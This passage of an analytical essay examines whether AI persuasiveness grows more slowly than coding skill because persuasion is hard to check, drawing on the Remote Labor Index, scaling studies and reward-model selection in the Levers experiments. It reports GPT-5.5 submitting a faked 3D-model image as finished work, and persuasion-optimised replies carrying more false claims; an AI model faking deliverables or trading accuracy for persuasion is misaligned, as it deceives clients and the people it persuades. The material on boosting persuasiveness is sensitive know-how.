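Data from inside AI companies fills part of the gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons projected from benchmark scores with horizons on the real work that OpenAI and Google give their models. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October, which bears directly on the premise because it concerns growth rates. But four months of data is too little to rely on, and employees probably give models harder work as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress.

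### Freelance projects as a counterexample

The Remote Labor Index is the most serious evidence against the premise. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built it from 240 real freelance projects, including architectural drawings, animations and data analysis, with a median of 11.5 hours of human work. There is no answer key, and human reviewers compare each AI submission with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that the best score was 2.5% in October 2025 and 16.1% by July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* gave a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

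Odds, the ratio of successes to failures, allow a rough comparison with software. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% multiplied the odds of success by about 27 in 13 months. On METR's software tasks in 2025, each doubling of the horizon multiplied the odds of success on a given task by about 1.8. At one doubling every 3.6 months, those odds would grow by a factor of about 9 in 13 months. Even the models that shared second place in Anthropic's table, with about 21%, had odds 10 times those of the 2025 record. Human-judged freelance work has therefore improved at least as fast as automatically scored software.

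Some of the rise came from better set-ups. In the July round, a second AI agent played a demanding client. It opened the files, took screenshots, compared them with the brief, and sent the work back until it was satisfied or the budget ran out. Fable 5 also had $150 to spend per project, while other models had $50. Both help explain how performance could improve so quickly on a task without an answer key. A finished drawing can be inspected, so the agent could crudely check the work at run time, even though people gave the final verdict.

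That check was far from accurate. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human reviewers with AI, 新智元 reports, the AI reviewers overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold, and Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. In one project GPT-5.5 had submitted a faked image of a 3D model, which a reviewer could discover only by opening the model itself. But the AI reviewers ranked the models in roughly the right order, and reinforcement learning needs a ranking more than it needs an accurate absolute score. (Ranking several attempts by one model may be harder than ranking different models.)

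So the premise fails if "better checks" means checks a computer can run without human judgement. A weaker version can survive, in which a rough check is enough if it ranks attempts approximately correctly and requires few resources. Even a rough check is harder for persuasion than for freelance work. A chatbot can reread its argument for a congestion charge, but the developer wants the argument to change someone's mind, and that result isn't in a file the chatbot can inspect.

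### What noise does to the speed of learning

The equation of Rad and colleagues gives a more exact idea of what a bad check costs. If σ, the spread of the scores, stays fixed, the time needed to reduce the share of wrong answers from p₀ to p₁ is

T = (σ / ηJ) · [F(p₀) − F(p₁)], where F(p) = 1/(1 − p) − 1/p + 2 ln(p/(1 − p))

Here η is again the learning rate, and J measures how well the check separates right answers from wrong ones. The bracket is 95 for going from 99% wrong to 90% wrong and 13.3 for going from 90% to 50%, so the earlier stage takes about seven times as long. J appears only outside the bracket, so a noisier check lengthens every stage of learning by the same factor.

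Experiments have not tested the equation at noise levels close to persuasion's. Plesner and colleagues found that reversing 20% of verdicts (J = 0.6) did little harm and reversing 40% (J = 0.2) did a lot. The check on a single persuasive reply in the earlier example had J = 0.04, equivalent to reversing 48% of verdicts. The equation may still hold at that level, but applying it to persuasion is extrapolation.

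To turn learning speed into a growth rate, one also has to know how the number of checks grows. Suppose that skill rises by a fixed amount, b, each time the amount of useful evidence increases tenfold. This kind of diminishing return is an assumption, chosen for simplicity. Since averaging out the noise takes a number of attempts proportional to 1/J², the skill S after N scored attempts is

S = a + b · log₁₀(N · J²)

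With the same N, persuasion (J = 0.04) trails tested code (J = 0.7) by b · log₁₀(306), or about 2.5b. If N grows tenfold every year for both, persuasion stays about two and a half years behind but improves at the same rate. Computer use followed the same pattern in METR's 2025 data, where its horizons were much shorter but grew at a similar rate.

Persuasion grows more slowly in this model because N is harder to increase. Computers check code, and developers can buy more computing every year, but people have to check persuasion. After three years of tenfold annual growth, the £2.2 million needed to match one modest coding run would become £2.2 billion a year for 786 million conversations, which is more than one for every person in the European Union. If developers could only double the number of conversations each year, S would grow at log₁₀ 2, or 30%, of the rate for code.

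Of Wei's five conditions, then, low noise mostly affects how far behind a skill is, while scalability affects how fast it improves. There are two ways around the scalability limit. A reward model trained on one batch of human outcomes can score any number of replies, though it introduces systematic errors of its own. A business that already tracks sales or donations can use them as checks without collecting more data.

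Code may not keep its advantage forever either. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of computing budgets and companies can no longer scale it up so easily. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November does not yet show a slowdown.

### How far behind code persuasion should be

Greenblatt's estimates suggest that persuasion, a task of intermediate verifiability, should improve at a rate closer to the slow extreme than to the fast one. Persuasion largely lacks a run-time check, and Greenblatt thinks that losing this check slows improvement much more than the further loss of the training-time check would.

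Greenblatt's figures allow a rough estimate of where the middle tier falls. Horizons were 20 times longer on easily checked software projects than on METR's standard tasks, and two or three times longer on METR's tasks than on tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies. If those three groups stand in for the three tiers, the first gap is 4.3 doublings and the second about 1.3, so the middle tier is about three-quarters of the way from the top tier to the bottom, measured in doublings. The groups are imperfect stand-ins, since METR's tasks have automatic scoring and a model can partly test its own work on them.

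There are two reasons not to apply the 20-fold figure directly to persuasion. First, the commenter on Greenblatt's post objected that easily checked projects are also easy to divide up. If that explains most of the gap, losing the run-time check matters less than it seems to.

Easy division may account for much of the level AI has reached on giant software projects, but it is a poor explanation for fast growth on tasks that are hard to divide. METR designs its tasks so that they can't be trivially split into independent pieces, and it counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Horizons on METR's tasks have still doubled every few months. Horizons on maths contest problems, which are short and hard to divide, were doubling about every three months in 2025.

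The second reason is the length of the task. Greenblatt's gap comes from projects that would take a person months, in which an unnoticed mistake can spoil all the work that depends on it. The conversations in the political persuasion experiments lasted about nine minutes. A clumsy second reply may lose a little goodwill, but only a few replies follow it. A run-time check therefore helps less, because errors have little time to accumulate.

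Persuasion's expected rate is therefore below the halfway point, but probably by less than the three-quarters calculation implies. Greenblatt also observed in April that the gap between METR's tasks and ordinary company work was not growing rapidly, which would mean that AI was improving at similar rates on both. Naam's later data suggest that the rates differ, but they are hard to reconcile with Greenblatt's estimate because they use an 80% success rate and the estimate uses 50%.

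### The problem of units

Attitude scales have an upper limit, unlike time horizons. A person who starts at 60 on a 100-point scale can move up by 40 at most, and stubbornness probably makes the real limit lower. If a chatbot's effect began at 13 points and doubled every four months, it would reach an impossible 104 points in a year. Progress in persuasion must therefore eventually look slow beside progress in code, however good or bad the checks are. If a forecaster predicts only that persuasive effects will grow more slowly than time horizons, being right will not be evidence about verifiability.

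Equal steps on either scale may not be equal gains in ability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no interval scale, on which each unit would represent the same improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. Benchmarks can usually show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. Time horizons have this problem too. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

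A time horizon makes no sense for some tasks. METR found almost no relation between a video's length and how hard a model finds questions about it. On the Remote Labor Index, projects that take people longer are not reliably harder for AI. A persuasive conversation lasts nine minutes regardless of the persuader's skill, so its length doesn't indicate its difficulty.

Two comparisons avoid most of these problems. The first is ordinal and shows only whether newer models persuade better than older ones or than skilled people. The second compares the persuasion gain from a generally better model with the gain from training on persuasion outcomes, using the same issues, the same scale and similar participants. Both gains are then in percentage points, and although a ceiling can still shrink them, it affects both.

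### Whether other influences outweigh the checks

Investment is the hardest influence to separate from verifiability. *METR Time Horizons* points out that AI companies focus disproportionately on coding, the skill that METR measures. Epoch AI likewise notes that companies have explicitly targeted maths and programming. These skills may have improved fastest because companies wanted them most, but companies also choose targets partly because they can make progress on them, and progress is easier when results are easy to check. Some of the effect of investment is therefore an indirect effect of verifiability, and a forecaster who subtracted the whole effect of investment would underestimate how much verifiability matters.

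This reasoning does not carry over to persuasion. Developers may decline to train models to change people's minds because the product would be controversial or invite regulation, or because they think it is wrong. Slow progress would then reflect that choice and would not be evidence that persuasion is hard to check. Progress could also be fast because of demand. Campaigns, advertisers and fraudsters have reasons to pay for a more persuasive model, and some of them can adapt a model with public weights without asking its developer.

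Self-driving suggests that money does not quickly overcome poor checks. Companies have spent billions on it over many years, yet progress was much slower than in software in METR's 2025 comparison. A failed attempt at persuasion, however, costs a few pounds and hurts nobody, so money can buy many more attempts.

Headroom could slow growth or speed it up. If the first chatbots were already close to the limit of what nine minutes of talk can achieve, even excellent checks would bring only small gains. If they were far below it, there may have been easy improvements that took few checks to find.

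Spillover sets a minimum growth rate for a skill that nobody trains. Greenblatt suggests that good judgement in a domain comes either from pre-training or from reinforcement learning in that domain, and does not yet transfer well between domains. Greenblatt also guesses that pre-training improves two to three times more slowly than AI overall. If both claims are right, persuasion would improve at a third to a half of the overall pace without any training of its own.

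However, pre-training has recently improved much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year. Seven months at the new rate lower it about as much as four years at the old one. OpenAI measured this on text from its own codebase, so the faster fall may reflect a better grasp of code more than of people. If the improvement is general, models' persuasive ability should have improved faster in 2026 without anyone intending it.

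### A forecast for persuasion

The forecast below is derived from these premises. None of Wei, Greenblatt or METR has published it, and it uses no evidence on how persuasive successive models have been.

If developers don't train models on persuasion outcomes, persuasiveness should rise in small, fairly steady steps as models improve in general, at perhaps a third to a half of the pace of skills that developers train directly. The theory can't give this rate in percentage points a year, but it does imply that newer models should usually be more persuasive than older ones, though small experiments will often fail to detect the difference.

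Where someone pays for outcome data or already has it, training on measured changes of mind should produce a jump in persuasiveness larger than the typical gain from one general model to the next. If returns diminish, so that going from 10,000 outcomes to 100,000 adds only as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, gains should then slow unless the supply of outcomes keeps multiplying. Jumps should come first where outcomes arrive quickly and cheaply, as with online sales and donations, later for attitudes measured a month after the conversation, and last for votes.

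The ordering is more reliable than the fractions. The Remote Labor Index shows that a skill judged by people can improve as fast as code, and Cotra's forecast for software looked too low within two months. The forecast for persuasion is more likely to be too low than too high, particularly if models turn out to persuade mainly with abilities that developers already train for other reasons, such as recalling relevant facts and explaining them clearly.

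## What larger models have added to persuasiveness

If nobody trains models on persuasion outcomes, the forecast is for small, fairly steady gains in persuasiveness as models improve in general. *Model scale*, the computation used to pre-train a model, is the easiest part of that improvement to study separately, because developers release families of models that differ mainly in size. Two research projects have measured how persuasiveness changes with scale, one using single messages and the other using conversations.

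### Single messages

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied text that people read once. Twenty-four models each wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten US policy issues, 720 in total. In April and May 2024, 25,982 American adults read one of these messages, a message written by a human, or nothing, and then said how much they agreed with the policy.

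Twenty-two of the models had public weights and between 70 million and 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers fine-tuned these models on the same 10,000 examples of following instructions, so that differences in post-training wouldn't be mistaken for effects of size. The other two, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, were leading commercial models. Their developers haven't disclosed their sizes, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each in their main analysis.

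A message from a model of average size moved attitudes by 5.8 percentage points. Each tenfold increase in parameters was associated with another 2.9 points (1.26 per unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count, 95% interval 0.65 to 1.87). Returns diminish because each extra point requires about 2.2 times as many parameters, so going from 100 billion to 220 billion adds only as much as going from 1 billion to 2.2 billion. Neither commercial model was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters.

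Returns may diminish faster than that. When the researchers compared several curves, the best fit was an S-shaped one that levels off at an effect of about 12 points. On that curve, a model with 30 trillion parameters would be only 1.25 points more persuasive than one with 300 billion. But a power law, which has no upper limit, fitted almost as well (its average prediction error was 1.51, compared with 1.40 for the S-shaped curve), and it implies a gain of perhaps 5 points. The researchers had not preregistered this comparison, and the top of the curve depends on two models of unknown size. The study is therefore good evidence that returns diminish, but weak evidence that persuasiveness has a limit.

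Much of the persuasive advantage of larger models seems to come from their ability to write legible messages that stay on topic and argue the correct side. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each message one point for each of these three qualities. Models that averaged 2 points or less had no estimated persuasive effect, and persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. Once the analysis adjusted for this score, size no longer significantly predicted persuasiveness. Message length, readability and the use of moral or emotional language were not significant predictors either. Both commercial models already had the maximum score, so greater size could not raise it.

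Bocconi University, where one of the researchers works, describes this as the reason for the frontier models' advantage. The paper's claim is more cautious, because the scores were not randomly assigned and a high score may accompany something else that persuades. If the explanation is right, however, size mainly improved the part of persuasion that is easy to check. GPT-4 could score this part without a test of whether people were persuaded, and it agreed with the researchers' own scoring 96% of the time.

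### Conversations

Hackenburg and colleagues then studied conversations in the three *Levers* experiments, whose results *Science* published in December 2025. The experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025, and 42,357 people in the UK took part a total of 76,977 times.

In all three experiments, participants gave the before-and-after ratings described earlier for three statements about one political issue, and also explained their view in writing. Most then talked to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them using a strategy chosen at random from eight. The rest were in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Conversations lasted between 2 and 10 turns. The researchers compared the two groups' average final ratings, adjusting for each person's initial ratings. The first scaling experiment covered ten issues with moderate public support, so that average attitudes would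 start well away from either end of the scale. Later conversations covered another 697 issues, for a total of 707.

The analysis of scale included 17 models, none trained specifically for persuasion. The researchers fine-tuned most of the public-weight models on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations. The rest had only their developers' post-training. The table shows a selection of the models, with a range for those that appeared in more than one experiment.

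| Model | Post-training by | Pre-training compute (10²¹ operations) | Persuasive effect (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | Researchers | 7 | 1.2 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | Researchers | 168 | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Researchers | About 750 | 5.2–5.9 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | Researchers | 768 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Researchers | About 37,000 | 8.1–8.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | Developer | About 2,600 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Developer | About 38,000 | 8.4–8.6 |
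| GPT-4.5 | Developer | About 210,000 | 10.5–11.4 |
| Grok-3 | Developer | About 464,000 | 9.1 |

For the first experiment, the line fitted to all the models is approximately

E = 1.4 + 1.59 · log₁₀(C / 10²¹)

where E is the persuasive effect in percentage points and C the number of operations in pre-training. The later experiments shift the line up or down slightly without changing its slope. Ten times the compute therefore adds 1.59 points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). The slope is 1.83 points (1.42 to 2.25) for the models that the researchers fine-tuned identically. This is the cleaner estimate, because the models' post-training did not differ.

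For models with their developers' own post-training, the slope was only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. This estimate is too imprecise to show that scale stops helping at the frontier, since the interval includes both zero and the 1.83 found for the other models. But scale does not reliably predict which commercial model persuades best. GPT-3.5 was as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with about a fifteenth of the compute, and Grok-3 was less persuasive than GPT-4.5 despite using roughly twice as much. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart, more than twice the expected gain from a tenfold increase in scale.

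Even with identical fine-tuning, compute does not fully determine persuasiveness. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen1.5-32B were trained with almost the same amount of compute, but the Qwen model was about 2 points more persuasive in the first experiment. It has four times as many parameters and was trained on just over a quarter as much text. One pair of models from different developers is weak evidence, but in the single-message study, parameter count also predicted persuasiveness far better than the amount of training text did.

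Both projects found that persuasiveness rises by a roughly constant amount each time scale is multiplied by ten, though one reports this as sharply diminishing returns and the other as reliable gains. The slope is steeper for single messages, probably because that study included tiny models that could barely write a coherent argument, which left more room for easy improvement. (The slopes can be roughly compared because multiplying the parameters by ten also multiplies the compute by ten if the amount of training text stays the same.)

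The conversation data also contain weak evidence that the gains from scale flatten as models grow. For the identically fine-tuned models, a flexible curve predicted the results better than a straight line, by about 1.9 standard errors. Hackenburg and colleagues kept the straight line because the difference was not significant. If the curve is closer to the truth, the line overstates what further scaling would add.

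The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the study's authors work, makes a stronger claim about the same experiments. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that persuasiveness increases with scale both for the public-weight models and for models post-trained by their developers. The claim about developer-post-trained models goes beyond the evidence, given the slope of 0.32 and its wide interval. The results better support the institute's other conclusion, that future gains are more likely to come from better post-training than from larger models.

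### From compute to a yearly rate

The institute plots most other capabilities, including software and biology skills, against time, but it plots persuasion against compute. Turning the slope into a yearly rate requires an assumption about how fast compute grows. If the compute for pre-training a leading model grows g-fold a year, scale adds

1.59 · log₁₀ g

percentage points a year. Fourfold growth gives 0.96, or about 1 point a year, and the uncertainty in the slope allows anything from 0.6 to 1.3. The result is not very sensitive to g: if compute only doubled each year, scale would add 0.5 points, and if it grew tenfold, 1.6. At 1 point a year, the effect of a frontier model, which Hackenburg and colleagues put at 10.6 points, would take about eleven years to double. With the slope of 0.32 for models post-trained by their developers, the gain would be only 0.2 points a year.

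This conversion is unreliable because compute is a poor measure of how much models improve in a year. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, as Epoch AI notes in its description of its capabilities index. If a developer matched GPT-4.5's general ability with 10²⁶ operations, less than half the estimate for GPT-4.5, the fitted line would predict that the new model is about half a point less persuasive. That prediction is hard to believe if persuasiveness depends on general ability.

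The *Levers* experiments measured scale only by the operations used in pre-training, so better algorithms can make a model more persuasive without increasing its measured scale. If a year of algorithmic progress added as much persuasiveness as a fourfold increase in compute, the yearly gain would double to about 1.9 points.

That assumption may be too generous. Some recent progress has come from training models to reason about mathematics and programming, and it is unclear how much this helps a chatbot argue for a congestion charge. The estimate of about 1 point a year therefore covers only the contribution of growing scale. Total progress without persuasion training could be faster if algorithmic gains carry over to persuasion, or slower if pre-training compute stops growing fourfold a year.

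The true scale of OpenAI's and xAI's models is also unknown, so the *Levers* experiments relied on outside estimates of their compute. If those estimates are wrong by different factors, they distort the slope for the commercial models. The slope of 1.83 for public-weight models is more reliable, because their developers disclose parameter counts and the amount of training text.

### What the slope says about verifiability

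Pre-training includes no feedback on whether a model has persuaded anyone, so any persuasiveness that comes with scale is a side effect. A gain of one or two points for each tenfold increase in compute fits the forecast of small, steady improvements.

But this is weak support, because the forecast included no estimate of the steps' size in percentage points. A slope of half a point or 3 points would have fitted about as well. A slope of zero would have counted against the idea that general progress spills over into persuasion. A very steep slope would have suggested that persuasion can improve quickly without any check on whether people change their minds.

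An experiment that compares models of different sizes cannot test the premise that better checks bring faster improvement, because none of the models had a check on persuasion during pre-training. Testing the premise requires adding such a check and measuring how much more persuasive the model becomes.

### Whether persuadees are near a limit

Another possible explanation for the modest slope is that the persuaders improved a great deal, but people will change their minds only so much in nine minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues mention influential theories of communication that imply hard psychological limits on how far people can be persuaded. If people were already close to such a limit, small gains would be weak evidence about verifiability.

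The researchers' estimate for the most persuasive conditions is evidence against this. They trained a statistical model to predict attitude change from the experiment, the AI model, its post-training, its prompt and any personalisation. They then picked the 500 conversations with the largest predicted changes, making each prediction from data that excluded that conversation. Picking the 500 largest observed changes instead would have selected many people whose attitudes changed for unrelated reasons.

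The selected conversations had an average effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 20 points, as in the earlier worked example, the margin of error is just under 2 points either way. The 6.5-point difference is as much as the fitted line would predict from a ten-thousandfold increase in compute. The models of early 2025 could therefore become considerably more persuasive without becoming larger. However, 30% of the factual claims in the selected conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

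The effect was larger still among people who initially disagreed with the position the AI was defending. The accepted manuscript gives 26.1 points for the most persuasive conditions, compared with 15.2 for the average condition. Hackenburg and colleagues had reported 26.5 in the July 2025 preprint, and the manuscript's own statement that the effect was 74.3% above average also implies 26.5. The discrepancy is too small to affect the argument. (The three slopes for model scale are the same in both versions.)

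Opponents rose more than everyone else partly because they start lower on the scale and have more room to rise. The scale's upper limit therefore lowers the overall average somewhat. It does not explain why larger models gained so little, because a rise of 26 points is at most about half of the room available to a typical opponent.

The pattern across models is also hard to reconcile with a limit on how far people can be persuaded. That limit should affect the best persuaders most and the worst hardly at all. Yet gains from larger models were already modest among models with effects of 5 to 8 points, well below the 15.9 reached in other conditions. The hint of flattening among the identically fine-tuned models appears at about 8 or 9 points, which is also too low to reflect such a limit.

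The single-message study also provides evidence that readers could be persuaded further, but that the models did not reliably produce the more persuasive messages. The persuasiveness of individual messages had a standard deviation of 3.4 points even after accounting for the model and the issue. A message one standard deviation above average was therefore more persuasive by about as much as the fitted line predicts for a fifteenfold increase in parameters.

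The ceiling of about 12 points in that study may still be real for short messages from models with no persuasion training. Hackenburg and colleagues note that such training could raise it. The 15.9 points achieved in conversation show that a limit estimated for one way of using AI need not apply to another, though they don't directly refute the ceiling because the countries, issues and formats differ.

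There could still be a limit somewhat above 16 points. Such a limit would slow progress as models approached it, whether or not developers trained them on persuasion outcomes. Outside experiments, people's reluctance to discuss politics with a chatbot may be an earlier obstacle. Participants in the *Levers* experiments stayed for an average of seven turns, though they could leave after two without losing their fee, but they had already signed up for a paid study. Reluctance to talk would reduce AI's influence on public opinion, but it cannot explain the modest slope in experiments where people did talk. The absence of any training for persuasion remains a more plausible explanation.

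## What post-training has added to persuasiveness

None of the models in the scale comparison had been trained on feedback from the people they tried to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues added this feedback in the second and third *Levers* experiments. Their results bear on the other half of the forecast, that training on measured changes of mind should raise persuasiveness by more than moving from one general model to the next usually does.

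### Turning changes of mind into a score

The first experiment produced 56,283 conversations, with the persuadee's attitude measured before and after each one. Collecting that many would cost about £160,000 at the rates assumed earlier. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on these data to make a reward model, which takes a conversation up to a given turn and predicts how much the persuadee's attitude will have changed by the end. They also trained it to predict the persuadee's next message, whether the persuadee gave the latest reply a thumbs-up, and the persuadee's ratings of the conversation. These extra tasks kept it from overfitting to noise in the attitude data.

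The chatbots used the reward model through *best-of-k selection*, which left their own parameters unchanged. After each message from the persuadee, the chatbot drafted 12 replies (20 in the third experiment), the reward model scored them, and the persuadee saw only the highest-scoring one.

| Model | Drafts per turn | Effect without reward model (pp) | Effect with it (pp) | Gain (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
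| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 5.93 | 8.97 | +3.04 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 12 | 7.64 | 9.76 | +2.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 12 | 8.38 | 8.09 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 12 | 8.55 | 8.40 | −0.15 |
| GPT-4.5 | 12 | 11.44 | 11.50 | +0.06 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 20 | 8.62 | 8.89 | +0.27 |
| Grok-3 | 20 | 9.05 | 9.66 | +0.61 |
| GPT-4.5 | 20 | 10.51 | 11.78 | +1.27 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 20 | 11.76 | 12.74 | +0.98 |

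(Llama 3.1 405B had an effect of 8.1 in the earlier table, which includes extra conversations with fact-heavy prompts.)

For the two Llama models together, the reward model added 2.32 points (95% interval 1.89 to 2.75) to an average effect of 7.3. The widely quoted 51% gain is for Llama 3.1 8B alone, the weakest persuader in the table, which rose from about 6 points to 9. For the models with their developers' own post-training, the reward model added only 0.63 points (0.21 to 1.05) to an average effect of 9.8, a gain of about 6%.

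The researchers also fine-tuned the Llama models to imitate 9,270 of the most successful conversations. This added 0.26 points (−0.17 to 0.69), too little to distinguish from zero. *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the experiments, attributes the large gains to post-training on "validated examples of persuasive conversations". That description fits imitation better than it fits the reward model, although only the reward model produced a clear gain.

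Noise may explain why imitation did so little. To find successful conversations, the researchers predicted each persuadee's final attitude from their starting attitude, the issue and their background. After dropping the weaker models' conversations, they kept the quarter in which the persuadee had moved furthest beyond the prediction. If, as before, ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and the true quality of conversations has one of 2 points, the persuadees in the top quarter moved about 25 points further than predicted, but only 1% of that, a quarter of a point, comes from better conversation. The rest is luck, which a model cannot learn by copying. The assumption is too rough for the close match with the measured 0.26 to mean much. This problem affects a reward model less because it learns from failures as well as successes, and luck tends to cancel out over thousands of conversations.

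However, some unknown part of the reward model's 2.32-point gain may not have come from the attitude data, which comprised 56,283 measured outcomes. GPT-4o is far more capable than Llama 3.1 8B, and could probably reject incoherent or off-topic drafts even without special training. In the single-message study, coherence and staying on topic seemed to explain most of the advantage of larger models. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the reward model with no selection, not with selection by an ordinary GPT-4o.

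### How much compute the gain is worth

The slope for model scale gives a way to express the reward model's gain as extra pre-training compute:

equivalent compute = 10^(gain / slope)

With the slope of 1.59 points for all models, a gain of 2.32 points is equivalent to using about 29 times the compute. The slope of 1.83 points for identically fine-tuned models is a better match for the Llama models, and it gives 19 times. Both figures are very uncertain, because sampling error in the gain and the slope means the first could be anywhere from about 11 to 180 and the second from about 9 to 50. If the compute for leading models grows fourfold a year, a 19-fold increase takes just over two years.

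Two Llama models can be compared directly, without the fitted line. Llama 3.1 405B took 51 times as much compute to train as Llama 3.1 8B, and was 1.7 points more persuasive when neither used a reward model. Adding a reward model made the 8B model 3.0 points more persuasive, which put it ahead of the 405B model without one and about level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems this way. Such people would still need a reward model, and the one in these experiments was a version of GPT-4o that had to score 12 drafts at every turn.

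The conversion does not work for the developers' models, because it requires that more compute reliably make models more persuasive. Dividing their gain of 0.63 points by their slope of 0.32 implies 93 times the compute, but using the top of the slope's interval implies only 2.2 times. The interval also includes zero and negative values. A positive slope close to zero would make the estimate extremely large, and a negative slope would imply that the reward model was equivalent to less compute.

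### Why developers' models gained less

A simple model of best-of-k selection shows what could limit the gain. If the drafts are independent and their persuasiveness follows a bell curve, then

gain = ρ · s · m_k

where s is the spread in persuasiveness among the drafts, ρ is the correlation between the reward model's scores and their real persuasiveness, and m_k is how many standard deviations the best of k drafts typically lies above the average.

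Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that s is small for the developers' models because heavy post-training makes their replies more alike, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. A small ρ would have the same effect. Weak models produce some plainly bad drafts, but a strong model may produce 12 good ones, and telling good replies apart is the hardest part of checking persuasion. More varied drafts would help if s is the problem, but developers need more or better outcome data if the problem is ρ.

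In the third experiment, GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o gained the most, even though they were already the most persuasive. The table therefore gives little support to the idea that the best persuaders had no room to improve. But the estimates for single models are imprecise, and GPT-4.5 had gained almost nothing in the second experiment.

The formula also shows why selection is a weak substitute for reinforcement learning. The value of m_k is 1.63 for 12 drafts and 1.87 for 20, so doubling the gain from 12 drafts would take more than 1,000 drafts per turn. Selecting from that many would also more often pick a reply that the reward model overrated. Reinforcement learning repeatedly samples from the model as it improves, so it can reach replies that the original model would almost never write, although it can also exploit a reward model's errors.

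Hackenburg and colleagues give another reason to think their result is a lower bound. All the drafts in a conversation followed the same persuasion strategy, so the reward model could not affect which strategy was used. Strategy matters a good deal, since models prompted to argue from facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models prompted only to be as persuasive as possible. This 27% improvement came from changing the prompt alone, and in points it is about as large as the reward model's effect on the Llama models. Finding the best of eight prompts still required surveys, but far fewer comparisons than training a model does.

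### The cost in accuracy

The reward model selected replies only by their predicted effect on attitudes. With the reward model, the Llama models made 1.15 more factual claims per conversation, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points (1.3 to 3.1). If the developer wants honest persuasion, this is a systematic error that surveying more people would not remove.

The false claims do not seem to make the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points compared with the ordinary fact-based prompt, but it became no more persuasive (the estimate was 0.7 points lower, which could be chance). AISI suggests that models that make more and more claims eventually run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker material.

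The extra claims probably explain only a small part of the reward model's gain. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion, so the 1.15 extra claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The reward model must also have been selecting for something else, perhaps relevance or a better answer to the persuadee's last objection.

This error is easier to correct than most errors in measuring persuasion, because a computer can check facts. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. A developer could subtract points for false claims before choosing a reply. Not all post-training reduces accuracy. Imitation raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points, perhaps because many of the conversations the Llama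 models copied came from GPT-4o.

### Two versions of GPT-4o

The largest gain from post-training in these experiments came from OpenAI's work rather than the researchers'. The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o are thought to have had the same pre-training, but as OpenAI released them, their persuasive effects were 8.62 and 11.76 points, a difference of 3.15 points (2.32 to 3.99). Hackenburg and colleagues' headline figure of 3.50 (2.91 to 4.09) also includes conversations in which both versions used the reward model.

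AISI says this gap exceeds the predicted benefit of 100 times more compute. That benefit is 3.19 points on the fitted line, which is less than the headline gap but more than the gap between the versions as released. By either measure, the newer version gained about as much in under eight months as increases in scale would add in three years.

OpenAI has not disclosed what changed in the training, so nobody outside the company can tell whether feedback about persuasion caused the improvement. Training the new version to give fuller answers, or answers that users like, could have made it more persuasive as a side effect. It made more than 25 factual claims per conversation when told to argue from facts, and fewer than 10 with other prompts. Its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower than the old version's.

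If the improvement was a side effect, it counts against the forecast, which expected only small, fairly steady gains without training on persuasion outcomes. In that case it also reverses the expected order, since OpenAI's undisclosed changes added much more than the reward model added to developers' models. One pair of models cannot establish what a typical update does, but it shows that "post-training matters more than scale" and "feedback on persuasion matters more than general progress" are different claims, and the experiments support the first much better than the second.

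The forecast fits the Llama results better. Their gain of 2.32 points is more than twice what growing scale adds in a year, and the researchers obtained it without reinforcement learning. But these results also lack a comparison with an ordinary GPT-4o as selector. The experiments used only one set of 56,283 conversations, so they cannot show whether gains slow as outcome data accumulate, as the forecast also predicts.

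### Fine-tuning and preference training compared

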